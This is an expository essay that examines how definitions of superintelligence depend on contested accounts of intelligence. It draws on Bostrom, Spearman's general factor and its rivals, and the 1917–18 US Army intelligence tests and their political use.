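# What social and cognitive accounts of intelligence imply for the concept of superintelligence

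## What superintelligence means and what a definition of it must settle

Superintelligence is hypothetical, and is usually defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most people who use the word have a machine in mind, though the definition doesn't require one. A lesser goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and discusses what might come after it.

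A target is well defined if informed people could agree on whether a given system has reached it. To agree on whether a system is superintelligent, they would need a shared account of what intelligence is, which intelligence researchers do not have.

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They use the same kind of prediction to answer questions or write software. An AI agent is a model that can carry out a task by taking a series of steps, such as running code or searching the web. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

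By late 2026, AI systems had proved that solutions of one version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. They had also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues list these results and call current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI.

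### Good's definition and Bostrom's

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the mathematician I. J. Good may have been the first to set out the idea. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity too, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

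Bostrom tentatively counts an intellect as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is looser than Good's definition. It covers any kind of intellect, not only machines. It requires superiority in "virtually all" domains of interest, where Good wrote "all", and Bostrom does not specify to whom the domains must be of interest. It also makes the comparison with "humans" rather than with the cleverest individual.

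A chapter later, Bostrom instead says that superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". He admits that this is "still quite vague", which Yorick Wilks (2019) picks up on in a critical lecture on the book. A system that far outperformed the typical adult in every domain, but not the leading specialist in any, would meet the first definition on a generous reading and fail the second.

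Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. At ten thousand times the speed of a brain, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would live there at once. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is vastly better in quality, as human thinking is better than that of elephants or chimpanzees.

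To count as superintelligent, a collective has to outperform the best existing collectives, and Bostrom sets that standard at the level of the early twenty-first century. He grants that present humanity could already count as approaching superintelligence against a Pleistocene baseline. Today's firms and states therefore fall short partly because of the date he chose, however far they outperform any one of their members. They also have real limits. *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone but can't play great chess at one second a move, no matter how many people it hires.

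Bostrom also marks levels on a curve of machine capability over time. The lowest, the human baseline, is the capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries around 2014. At a higher level, which he calls the civilization baseline, the machine matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. "Strong superintelligence" lies vastly above that. Superintelligence without the "strong" begins somewhere between the two baselines, which are very far apart.

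### Five questions

A sharper definition of superintelligence must specify who or what has the intelligence, which tasks count and how much each one counts, what kind of scale the result is measured on, which humans are the comparison, and how large the margin must be.

The bearer of superintelligence could be a model, a thousand copies of a model working together, or a company that uses both people and models. Good noticed the difficulty of identifying the bearer before he wrote his definition. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected machines to link up and act as one, which would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate by slow speech. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

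Choosing the tasks means judging what is worth doing. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, show this for definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter counts "economically valuable work". One well-known framework leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, while the Apple founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which the machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. The phrase "domains of interest" leaves the same choices open. Weighting the tasks adds more judgments, which makes the problem worse. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, imagine someone who lists every type of task, weights each one, scores a system on all of them and combines the results into a single figure, say 3.56. There would always be another, about equally plausible model that gave a very different figure.

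A definition must also settle the scale of comparison. A ranking is enough to support "more intelligent than", but "greatly exceeds" requires meaningful distances between ranks. Chess has these in the Elo rating system, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to take about 91 per cent of the available points. General intelligence has no such unit. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ is 6,455. He writes that nobody would know what it could do, or even whether it had as much general intelligence as a normal adult, because it might just contain special-purpose tricks for IQ questions.

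The comparison class is the set of humans a system competes with and the tools, time and organisation they may use. Good does not specify what equipment his cleverest man has, while the adult in Bostrom's human baseline has whatever a developed country offers. Genewein and colleagues set the standard at large groups of human experts and add that better technology and education make people more capable, so a standard based on human performance changes over time. As for the margin, Bostrom defines "much faster" as several orders of magnitude but gives no figure for "greatly".

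A chess program shows how far the verdict depends on all this. Bostrom denies that the program Deep Fritz is a superintelligence, since it is smart only at chess. Suppose, though, that there are two tasks, chess and filling in a tax return, each marked out of 100 (the marks are invented). The program gets 100 and 0. A person alone gets 40 and 70, and the same person with a copy of the program gets 100 and 70. Let chess carry weight $w$ and the tax return $1-w$. The program then beats the unaided person when

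$$100w > 40w + 70(1-w),$$

which holds when $w$ is above about 0.54. So a judge who cares mainly about chess ranks the program higher, and a judge who cares equally about both tasks ranks the person higher. Against the person who owns a copy, the program never wins. The best it can do is draw, when chess is all that counts. Its lead at chess is 60 points or nothing, depending on whether the human may use a laptop, and the program is the same in both cases. (The sum also assumes that a mark in chess is worth a mark in tax returns, which is the problem of scale again.)

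Defenders of the concept have a good reply to the problem of weighting tasks. The weights affect the ranking only when each side is better at something. A machine that did at least as well as people on every task, and better on some, would rank higher under any weighting, a relation called dominance. If superintelligence means dominance by a wide margin, people don't have to agree on how much weight to give chess. The reply is less helpful in settling the comparison class, because people may be able to use the machine themselves, as the chess player does.

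### Three accounts of intelligence

The psychometric account begins with differences between people. Researchers give many people many tests and study how the scores vary together. The scores correlate positively, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor or g, summarises the pattern, though researchers dispute whether g also causes it. This tradition makes intelligence sound like a single quantity, such as height. However, its evidence comes from one species, a limitation that Chilson and Schwitzgebel emphasise. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, yet nobody should conclude from this that human-level AGI has arrived. Skill at such puzzles may go along with wider competence in people, but it need not do so in a machine.

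Cognitive accounts explain how a mind gets its results, including what it can hold in memory, how it learns and how it plans. On these accounts, intelligence looks like a collection of mechanisms, each with its own limits. The psychologist Howard Gardner, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, holds that humans come prepared for a number of specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose faculty. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, which makes it a matter of degree along a great many dimensions. That makes intelligence hard to measure on a single scale, but it does not count against superintelligence as such. Bostrom uses the same sort of evidence in its favour. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but are normal in most other ways, so ordinary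 musical ability must need special circuitry beyond general processing power. A machine might then have further talents for which no human brain has the circuitry.

Social and distributed accounts place much of intelligence outside the individual, in groups, tools and inherited knowledge. A modest version holds that culture makes individuals cleverer by giving them language, arithmetic and books. A stronger version, distributed cognition, holds that a system of people and instruments does some thinking that none of its members does. Individualism about intelligence is the view that intelligence belongs to single persons or systems and that a tester can measure it in each alone. Both versions challenge this view, but only the stronger one denies that the individual is the right unit.

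Bostrom accepts much of this, crediting language, writing, printing, larger populations and better institutions with huge gains in humanity's collective intelligence. But he argues that many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, while ants in large, orderly societies and chimpanzees trained intensively by humans come nowhere near them. He concludes that much of the difference lies in the architecture of the human brain. This is a good argument against attributing the difference entirely to social organisation. It is weaker against the claim that culture matters, because even a small band has a language and techniques that its members learned from their elders.

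### Five assumptions

Talk of superintelligence tends to carry five assumptions with it, which people often accept or reject as a package:

1. Intelligence is one quantity, so that any two systems stand in an order of more and less.
2. It belongs to individuals, whether persons or machines.
3. Its scale continues past the human range, with a great deal of room above the cleverest person.
4. One can separate it from its surroundings and from goals, so that a system has its level of intelligence wherever it is and whatever it wants.
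5. More of it brings more power over the world and faster self-improvement.

These claims are logically independent. Someone could think intelligence belongs to groups and still expect a group of machines to far surpass humanity, or accept that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale but doubt that ranking high on it brings much power.

Bostrom, the usual target of critics, does not hold all five. His collective form of superintelligence contradicts the second. He firmly holds the third, partly for physical reasons. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a modern processor runs at around two billion cycles per second, and a computer does not have to fit inside a skull. He is divided on the fourth. He holds that a system's abilities do not determine its final goals, and he warns against treating intelligence as wisdom, since a superbly coordinated organisation might still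 ignore the risk that destroys it. But he includes surroundings in his human baseline, because his representative adult keeps technological aids.

Bostrom's position is hardest to pin down on the first assumption. His curve of machine capability has a single vertical axis, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite his account of it as a clear case of ranking all minds on one scale. Yet he also writes that there may be "no definite ordering" among the three forms of superintelligence in what each can do directly. He suggests that a large enough collective might be enormously productive economically but unable to strategise. He still treats the forms as equivalent because he claims that each could indirectly do what the others can, by developing, in time, the technology to create them. If that is right, an uneven set of abilities is temporary, and it matters little that no single number describes it.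 But this claim is a version of the fifth assumption, that intelligence can be turned into more intelligence, so his case for ignoring the differences between kinds of intelligence depends on how well self-improvement works.

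## Spearman's school marks and the general factor of intelligence

The assumption that intelligence is one quantity owes much of its scientific standing to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman (1904) wanted to know whether simple laboratory tests were related to intelligence in ordinary life. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, he compared children's class rank with how finely they could distinguish tones, shades of grey or weights.

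Spearman tested 123 people, most of them children. Twenty-four were the oldest pupils of a village school in Berkshire, whom he tested one at a time at his home. Others came from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. To test pitch discrimination, he used a monochord, a single-stringed instrument, and narrowed the gap between two notes until the child got only about eight answers in ten right. Without first defining intelligence, he collected four measures that people already called by that name: examination rank, examination rank corrected for age, teachers' opinions of who was bright, and common sense out of school.

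His main results are correlations. To correlate two sets of marks, one converts each pupil's mark into a distance above or below the class average, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread), multiplies each pupil's two distances together and averages the products. The result is 1 if one set of marks rises in a straight line with the other, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. These are the correlations for the preparatory school. The pitch and music columns cover only the twenty-two boys who were taking music lessons.

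| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Surprisingly, musical ability correlates more strongly with Latin and Greek (0.63) than with the ability to tell pitches apart (0.40).

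Spearman also noticed that the correlations shrink almost without exception from left to right and from top to bottom of the table. A single common cause would produce this pattern. Suppose each measure $i$ depends on one shared factor with strength $l_i$, and otherwise only on things specific to that measure. Then the correlation between two measures is $r_{ij} = l_i l_j$, and certain products of correlations must be equal. For example, the correlation of classics with pitch times that of English with music should equal the correlation of classics with music times that of English with pitch. In the table, these products are 0.337 and 0.340. Spearman later relied heavily on this kind of check.

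He also argued that measurement errors lower correlations, and he corrected for them. In the village school, the average correlation was 0.38 between the measures of intelligence and the sensory tests, 0.55 among the measures of intelligence, and 0.25 among the sensory tests. He divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 and got slightly more than 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. After averaging this with the result of a second method, he settled on 1.00 and concluded that what the intelligences share is exactly what the senses share. He tested the formula by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of bands on a target, and it gave 1.00. With twenty-four children, a result above 1 is better evidence of noise than of a perfect correlation. He also excluded a session at the preparatory school in which the masters had left the room and the boys passed the weights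 from hand to hand. The correlations from that session were 0.12 and 0.13.

Spearman stated his conclusion more cautiously than its reputation suggests. He attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and wrote that the law needed far more evidence before anyone accepted it. Most of the argument since then has been about whether there is one such function or a group of them.

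### How factor analysis turns many tests into one number

Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising a table of correlations with a few numbers. The first principal component is closely related and easier to explain. Every test is first rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Each person then gets a weighted total of their scores, using the same weights for everyone, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. The first principal component is the weighted total with the largest possible variance across people. That variance divided by the number of tests is the share of all the variation that the component captures.

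When $k$ tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value $r$, the best weights are equal and the share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, a single factor can account for 60 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 20 per cent, or one test's worth, if the tests are unrelated. For Spearman's six measures the figure is about 68 per cent, which is a little high by later standards. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the usual figure for people at 40 to 60 per cent.

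Unlike principal component analysis, factor analysis proper models only the variance that the tests share. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the common factor explains 50 per cent of the total variance and the first principal component explains 60 per cent. People call either one g, and the difference matters little to the dispute.

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, stress that whenever every correlation in a table is positive, a single factor that correlates positively with every test follows as a matter of algebra. This factor can be large even when the correlations are random. The essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) describes a simulation with a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, in which one factor explained 47 per cent of the variance on average. With six tests the average fell to 43 per cent, so the objection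 is weaker for a large battery of real tests than for a small one. The essay also analyses car models. The leading factor there correlates positively with price, weight, horsepower and nearly everything else except fuel economy. It amounts to how big a car is, which is a good description but does not correspond to any particular part of the car.

Spearman's own theory made a stronger, testable claim than this, that a single factor explains all the correlations between tests. The claim failed because, in larger data sets, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly than their shared link to g can explain. As a contributor to Cato Unbound (2007) points out, a table of entirely positive correlations can need any number of dimensions. The weaker claim that one dimension is much larger than the rest has survived. Researchers therefore distinguish psychometric g, a statistical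 summary that hardly anyone disputes, from psychological g, a real capacity inside people that would make their scores correlate.

### Three ways to get g without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson produced a rival explanation, using dice at first. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them.

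In a simple model, a mind has 100 bonds, and a person's strength in one is independent of their strength in any other. Each test uses 50 bonds picked at random, and the score is the sum of their strengths. Each bond in one test has an even chance of being in another, so two tests share 25 on average. Only the shared bonds make the scores move together, so the correlation is 25 out of 50, or 0.5. More generally, tests that use fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the bonds correlate at $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$. If five tests each use half the bonds, every pair correlates at about 0.5, and the first component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance, which is the top of the range for real people. Yet the model contains no general ability, and only about three of the 100 bonds enter all five tests.

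Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. On this view, any bond can help with any test, so each is a small piece of general ability from the outset, and the model only divides g into parts. The objection has some merit, since a person's total bond strength does behave much as g should, with higher totals leading to better results on most tests. But two people with the same total can be strong in quite different bonds, so they can have the same g without sharing any one strength. Two findings also count against the model. Some very narrow tests are among the best measures of g, which is hard to explain if g reflects how many bonds a test uses, and brain damage can be more selective than a random scattering of bonds would allow. Correlations between tests can't show whether Thomson's model or Spearman's is right. *Measuring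 mental capacity* fits an updated version of the bonds model and finds it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different things about the brain.

Mutualism puts the cause in development. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compare the mind to a lake. If ecologists surveyed many lakes and found that clear water, plentiful fish and varied plants tended to occur together, they wouldn't have to posit a lake factor, because each of these can help the others along. In the same way, better short-term memory helps a child develop cognitive strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In the model each process $x_i$ grows according to

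$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i},$$

where $a_i$ is its rate of growth, $K_i$ the ceiling it would reach alone and $M_{ij}$ the help it gets from process $j$. Growth stops when $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$, so an adult's level in one process includes a contribution from all the processes that helped it. Suppose there are only two processes, with equally variable and unrelated ceilings, and each helps the other with a weight of 0.25. Solving the two equations gives adult levels that correlate at $2(0.25)/(1+0.25^2)$, or 0.47. The children started with no correlation at all.

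This model shows that mutual help can produce the positive manifold, but not how strong that help is in real children. If the model is right, g has no causal role, and van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) conclude in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that looking for g in the genes or the brain is useless.

Kovacs and Conway's own proposal, process overlap theory, gives the most specific mechanism. Most mental tests need executive processes, which keep attention on the task and hold information in mind despite distraction, as well as processes specific to the test, such as verbal or spatial ones. The executive processes act as a bottleneck because strength elsewhere can't make up for weakness in them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone keeps track of the task on only half the questions. They can't score much above 50 per cent on any of these tests,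 however large their vocabulary. If they keep track on 98 per cent, their score depends almost entirely on vocabulary or spatial skill.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) review evidence that tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability than among people of low ability, and that a person's worst performances are a better guide to g than their best. The bottleneck explains these findings, which a single ability does not obviously predict. Kovacs and Conway admit that the theory is still vague about which executive processes are involved, but they insist that there are several, so g is not a single central executive.

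### The case for g

None of the rival accounts eliminates g, and the evidence that it is robust is very good. Hundreds of studies have found the positive manifold, and Kovacs and Conway, who reject psychological g, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. The finding is not limited to Western countries. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) looked for data from places where a culture-bound trait would be least likely to appear. According to their university, Utah Valley University, g appeared in 94 of 97 data sets. The first factor explained about 46 per cent of the variance on average, much as it does in Western samples.

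Different tests also yield the same g. In *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues gave one group of people three separate test batteries, and the general factors from the three correlated almost perfectly. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the result with five batteries. This answers the complaint that g depends on which tests a psychologist picks, but it doesn't favour a single cause over Thomson's bonds. In the example with 100 bonds, if two batteries each contain twenty tests drawn at random, each battery's total depends on nearly all the bonds, and the two totals correlate at about 20/21, or 0.95.

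The general factor, g, is most useful for prediction, but it predicts job performance less well than its supporters used to think. Its link with school work is strong. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared the general factor in tests of cognitive ability with the general factor in tests of reading, mathematics and other attainments, and found an average correlation of 0.83. The correlation with job performance is much lower. The standard estimate was 0.51 for years, until a 2022 reanalysis of the twentieth-century studies cut it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), using data from this century on some 40,000 people, reports 0.22. At that figure, g accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 26 per cent at the old estimate. Defenders of g reply that most of these studies use supervisors' ratings, which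 may miss how much a worker knows.

Even if g predicted outcomes strongly, that would not make it a cause. Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, an index that combines income, education and social standing. The index predicts a great deal about people's lives, but high socioeconomic status does not cause a high income, because income is one of the things that determine the status.

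### Several intelligences

Other psychologists have denied that one factor is enough. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a set of separate "primary mental abilities", each with its own group of tests. He was right that tests form such groups, and every serious model now includes them. But he first assumed that the abilities were uncorrelated. They turned out to correlate, so a general factor was reintroduced at a higher level to account for what they share.

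Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences goes further and counts musical ability, among others, as a separate intelligence. The best evidence for separateness is that injury to one part of the brain can damage spatial ability and spare language, while injury elsewhere can do the reverse. This would be hard to explain if people used one general ability for both. The evidence against Gardner is the positive manifold, which already appeared in Spearman's school marks as a correlation of 0.63 between music and classics. Both findings can be true, since abilities that rely on separate mechanisms may still vary together across people, as mutualism predicts.

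Robert Sternberg objects that tests reward analytical reasoning and neglect creative and practical thinking. A correlation of 0.22 between test scores and job performance leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained, but diligence or luck could account for it as easily as another kind of intelligence. Common sense is a practical quality, and Spearman's ratings of it correlated with his general factor at 0.98 after correction. Those ratings are weak evidence because they record other people's impressions of a few dozen village children at most, but they hardly suggest that practical intelligence is a separate faculty.

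The usual compromise is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Carroll's version has three levels, with narrow, specialised abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top (Floyd, 2013). The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned skills, and crystallised ability, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. The two can change at different rates. Over the twentieth century, scores on one well-known test of fluid reasoning rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by two or three points in half a century.

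The top level of the hierarchy, g, is the least secure. A model that leaves g out and lets the broad abilities correlate can fit the same data. What comes closest to g also depends on whether one compares broad abilities or individual tests. *More than just 1 g* notes that fluid reasoning is the closest broad ability, but the individual tests that measure g best tend to be tests of acquired knowledge.

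### What a machine could have more of

Correlations between tests exist only because people differ. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still reason and remember but would have no g, because nobody would be left to differ from. Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, likewise wrote that one could discover a mental process by studying one person, but a factor only by studying several.

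A factor that describes differences among people therefore need not be a quantity that a machine could have more of. Anything that all healthy adults have in equal measure contributes nothing to g, however much thinking depends on it. What a machine would need to have more g than people also depends on why the tests correlate. Some defenders of psychological g have identified it with the speed of mental operations. If they were right, a faster machine would have more of it, and Bostrom's comparison of neurons with processors would be directly relevant. On Thomson's account, the machine would need more bonds, or stronger ones. If g comes from processes helping one another during childhood, a machine built in some other way might have no counterpart to it. If g is mostly a bottleneck in attention, removing the bottleneck would leave a collection of specific abilities, each with its own limits.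 Human data give this last possibility some support, since abilities correlate least among the people who score highest.

Even if psychological g were real, IQ would have another limitation, because an IQ score is a rank within a population, written as a number. Test makers fit the raw scores from a sample to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 130 means doing better than about 98 per cent of people. The top scorer among eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, which is an IQ of roughly 195. Higher scores would not correspond to any rank in that population. If the population doubled, the top score would rise by a point or two without anyone having become cleverer. In practice, the limit is much lower because test makers use far smaller samples. Kaufman and colleagues had 4,969 people for one of their batteries,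 and the top rank in a sample of that size corresponds to an IQ of about 153.

Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455. Read literally, that score is 424 standard deviations above the average, a rank held by one person in a population whose size would take some 39,000 digits to write. No such population exists, so the number has no meaning as an IQ.

But ability can exceed that of the top-ranked person, just as a giraffe is taller than the tallest person. Height has a unit, so we can measure it beyond the human range, but general intelligence has no such unit.

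A defender of superintelligence can accept nearly all of this. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance across domains, without mentioning g or IQ, so a machine that did far better than people at every task would qualify whatever explains the positive correlations among human test scores. The defender can treat g as shorthand for how someone does on a group of tests, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest one might, and use "intelligence" the same way for machines. But if a machine's abilities are uneven, the defender needs to decide how much weight to give each one, and g can't provide those weights because it is based on how human scores happen to vary.

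The defender also cannot rely on testing a few abilities and guessing at the rest, as an examiner can with people. Whether this works for machines depends on how scores vary from one machine to another, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

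## The US Army tests of 1917–1918 and intelligence as a social classification

Spearman tested his village schoolchildren one at a time at his home. Thirteen years after he published the results, the US Army began testing men in groups, and by early 1919 it had tested some 1.7 million. Robert Yerkes, president of the American Psychological Association, led the work. According to Yerkes (1918), in *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army*, committees of psychologists prepared the methods from April 1917 until August, when the Army's Surgeon General accepted them for trial.

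Men who could read a newspaper and write a letter home in English usually took a written test, the Army Alpha. ASVAB's *Army Alpha*, a page on a website about the American military's current entrance test, gives sample items. In one, men had to work out how many mules a dealer had if he bought them for $1,200, sold them for $1,500 and made $50 on each. In another, they saw the words of "a sick man is always happy" in jumbled order and had to say whether the sentence was true. Other questions depended on what a man happened to know, such as whether denim is a dance, a food, a fabric or a drink.

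Men who could not read or speak English well took the Army Beta, which had no written questions. Examiners explained it with gestures and short commands while a demonstrator worked through examples. The seven parts included tracing mazes, counting cubes in drawings of stacks, and drawing in what was missing from pictures, such as a pig's tail or a tennis net. Each part lasted three minutes at most. In one, a man had two minutes to replace ninety numbers with the matching symbols from a key. Some men took the tests in mess halls or storage buildings, and some sat on the floor.

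The score made little difference for most recruits. Officers received a rating from A to D− for each man, and some ignored it. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Army discharged 0.5 per cent of the men it tested and sent a little over 1 per cent to labour units or to battalions that prepared weaker men for regular duty.

The published averages caused much more of a stir. Psychologists converted the scores into mental ages. A person's mental age is the age at which the average child does equally well. New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests* reprints the figures from a later book by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. The average was about 13 for white Americans, 11.34 for Russian immigrants, 11.01 for Italians, 10.74 for Poles and 10.41 for black Americans. Psychologists of the time used "moron" as a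 technical term for an adult with a mental age of roughly eight to twelve, so the figures seemed to put the average member of whole nations in that class.

The alarm about the overall average came from a misunderstanding. Test scores stop rising with age during adolescence, and less adequate research before the war had put the end of that rise at about sixteen. The Army's data lowered the estimate to thirteen or fourteen. The standard for an average adult therefore fell by two years or more, although adults themselves had not changed. Edwin Boring, who had worked on the Army tests, responded to talk of "a nation of fourteen-year-olds" in a 1923 magazine article, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. He replied that, by the same reasoning, Americans were a nation of twenty-year-olds in height.

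### Gould's critique and the replies

Gould made the tests notorious again in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that the Beta test confused and frightened the men who took it, that its pictures favoured people who knew American life, and that its time limits were absurd. He wrote that it was "ludicrous" to think that the result measured intelligence. He gave the test to 53 Harvard students, and on three of the seven parts most of them ran out of time.

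Warne and colleagues dispute nearly all of this. Gould took the many scores of zero as a sign that men had not understood the instructions, but an average of 5.1 per cent of men scored zero on each part of the Beta, and 9.7 per cent did on the worst part. Those figures come from men who could read well enough to take the Alpha too, so they probably understate the confusion among the men the Beta was meant for. Better evidence against Gould's reading is that only 4 per cent of all Beta takers had a total below 10 out of 118. Gould also quoted a complaint from Camp Hancock in Georgia that men at the back of the room could not hear. He attributed it to the chief tester, but it came from one of fourteen commanding officers at the camp, and the other thirteen were favourable.

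Zero scores were a bigger problem on the Alpha. Snyderman and Herrnstein (1983), in *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924*, cite a critic who noticed in 1923 that zero was the most common score on six of the Alpha's eight parts.

It is harder to tell whether the Beta measured intelligence. Its scores correlated at 0.81 with Alpha scores and at 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet, the leading individual test. Warne and colleagues gave the Beta to 205 students and found that scores on its parts mostly correlated positively with each other, as in other intelligence tests. (They registered their analysis plan beforehand because they knew they disliked Gould's book.) But the students' total scores were not very reliable and correlated at only 0.14 with their grades.

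The wartime figures are stronger, but they have more than one explanation. Among men of similar background, Beta scores correlated at about 0.55 with years of schooling. This could be because clever people stay in school longer, because school teaches people to do well on tests, or both. William Bagley, a critic of the tests, argued in 1924 that when the men came from different backgrounds, the scores mostly measured educational opportunity. He pointed out that Alpha scores were higher in states with more efficient schools.

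Gould's most serious charge concerned the political use of the Army data. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, used the data in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to argue that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were innately less intelligent than "Nordic" ones and that the United States should keep them out. A year later, Congress passed an immigration act with national quotas that excluded most of them. Gould wrote that the congressional debates "continually invoke the army data".

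The congressional record offers little support for the claim that the Army tests influenced the Immigration Act of 1924. Snyderman and Herrnstein found no reference to intelligence in the Act's 32 sections and only one mention of the Army data in more than 600 pages of floor debate. A congressman from Tennessee raised the data, and a congressman from New York rebutted him the same day. When a witness praised Brigham's book to the Senate immigration committee, the chairman replied that "we can not take them as a real test". Snyderman and Herrnstein admit that they did not search the committee hearings exhaustively, and the record might not show an influence on public opinion. Cave (2020) may therefore still be right to hold, in *The Problem with Intelligence*, that the book contributed to stricter immigration laws.

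Psychologists also disagreed about Brigham's conclusions. Immigrants who had lived in America for over twenty years scored the same on average as people born there, and recent arrivals scored lower. Brigham inferred that the newer immigrants were innately less intelligent. The obvious alternative is that living in America makes people better at American tests. Boring, who reviewed the book, listed five other explanations and wrote that Brigham was probably wrong. Brigham recanted in 1930.

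### Who decides what counts

Even if the Army tests measured something real and useful, one can ask who chose the tasks and what the scores were for. On the sociological account, intelligence is partly a classification, like a credit rating. An institution decides which performances count, turns them into a score and uses the score to place people. That placement then affects what they learn and do. The Army placed few men by their scores, but civilian institutions went further. Brigham created the first version of the SAT, the American college entrance test. *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*, by the educational organisation Facing History and Ourselves, quotes the psychologist Fred Kuhlman, who wrote in 1924 that intelligence tests "decide the fate of thousands of human beings every year".

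The Beta's time limits are a small example of such a decision. In trials with longer limits, literate men who took both tests did better on the Beta than on the Alpha. The psychologists wanted comparable scores, so they shortened the limits, which made speed matter more. Boring defended the use of speed in tests by comparing intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. He also mentioned that some competent Army surgeons scored low.

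The journalist Walter Lippmann used sport to make a similar point. *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (Lippmann, 1922) imagines a committee that has to devise a one-hour test of every man's athletic ability for his whole career. Its members are two American football coaches, a boxing promoter and a golf writer. Their test might favour the sports they know and underrate swimmers.

Boring's article is famous for the sentence "Intelligence is what the tests test", which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss as part of the complaint that intelligence testing is circular. In context, the sentence is more of a warning. Boring called it a narrow definition, useful as a starting point until further research allowed a wider one, and he wished psychologists had chosen a technical term because the ordinary word means so much more. Taken literally, the definition is precise but gives no reason to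 care about the score. It can mislead when someone measures intelligence in this narrow sense and draws conclusions about intelligence in the broad sense, as Brigham did. People can make the same mistake with machines, because a system could meet a well-defined target such as "scores higher than any human on these twenty benchmarks" without being what most people mean by a superintelligence.

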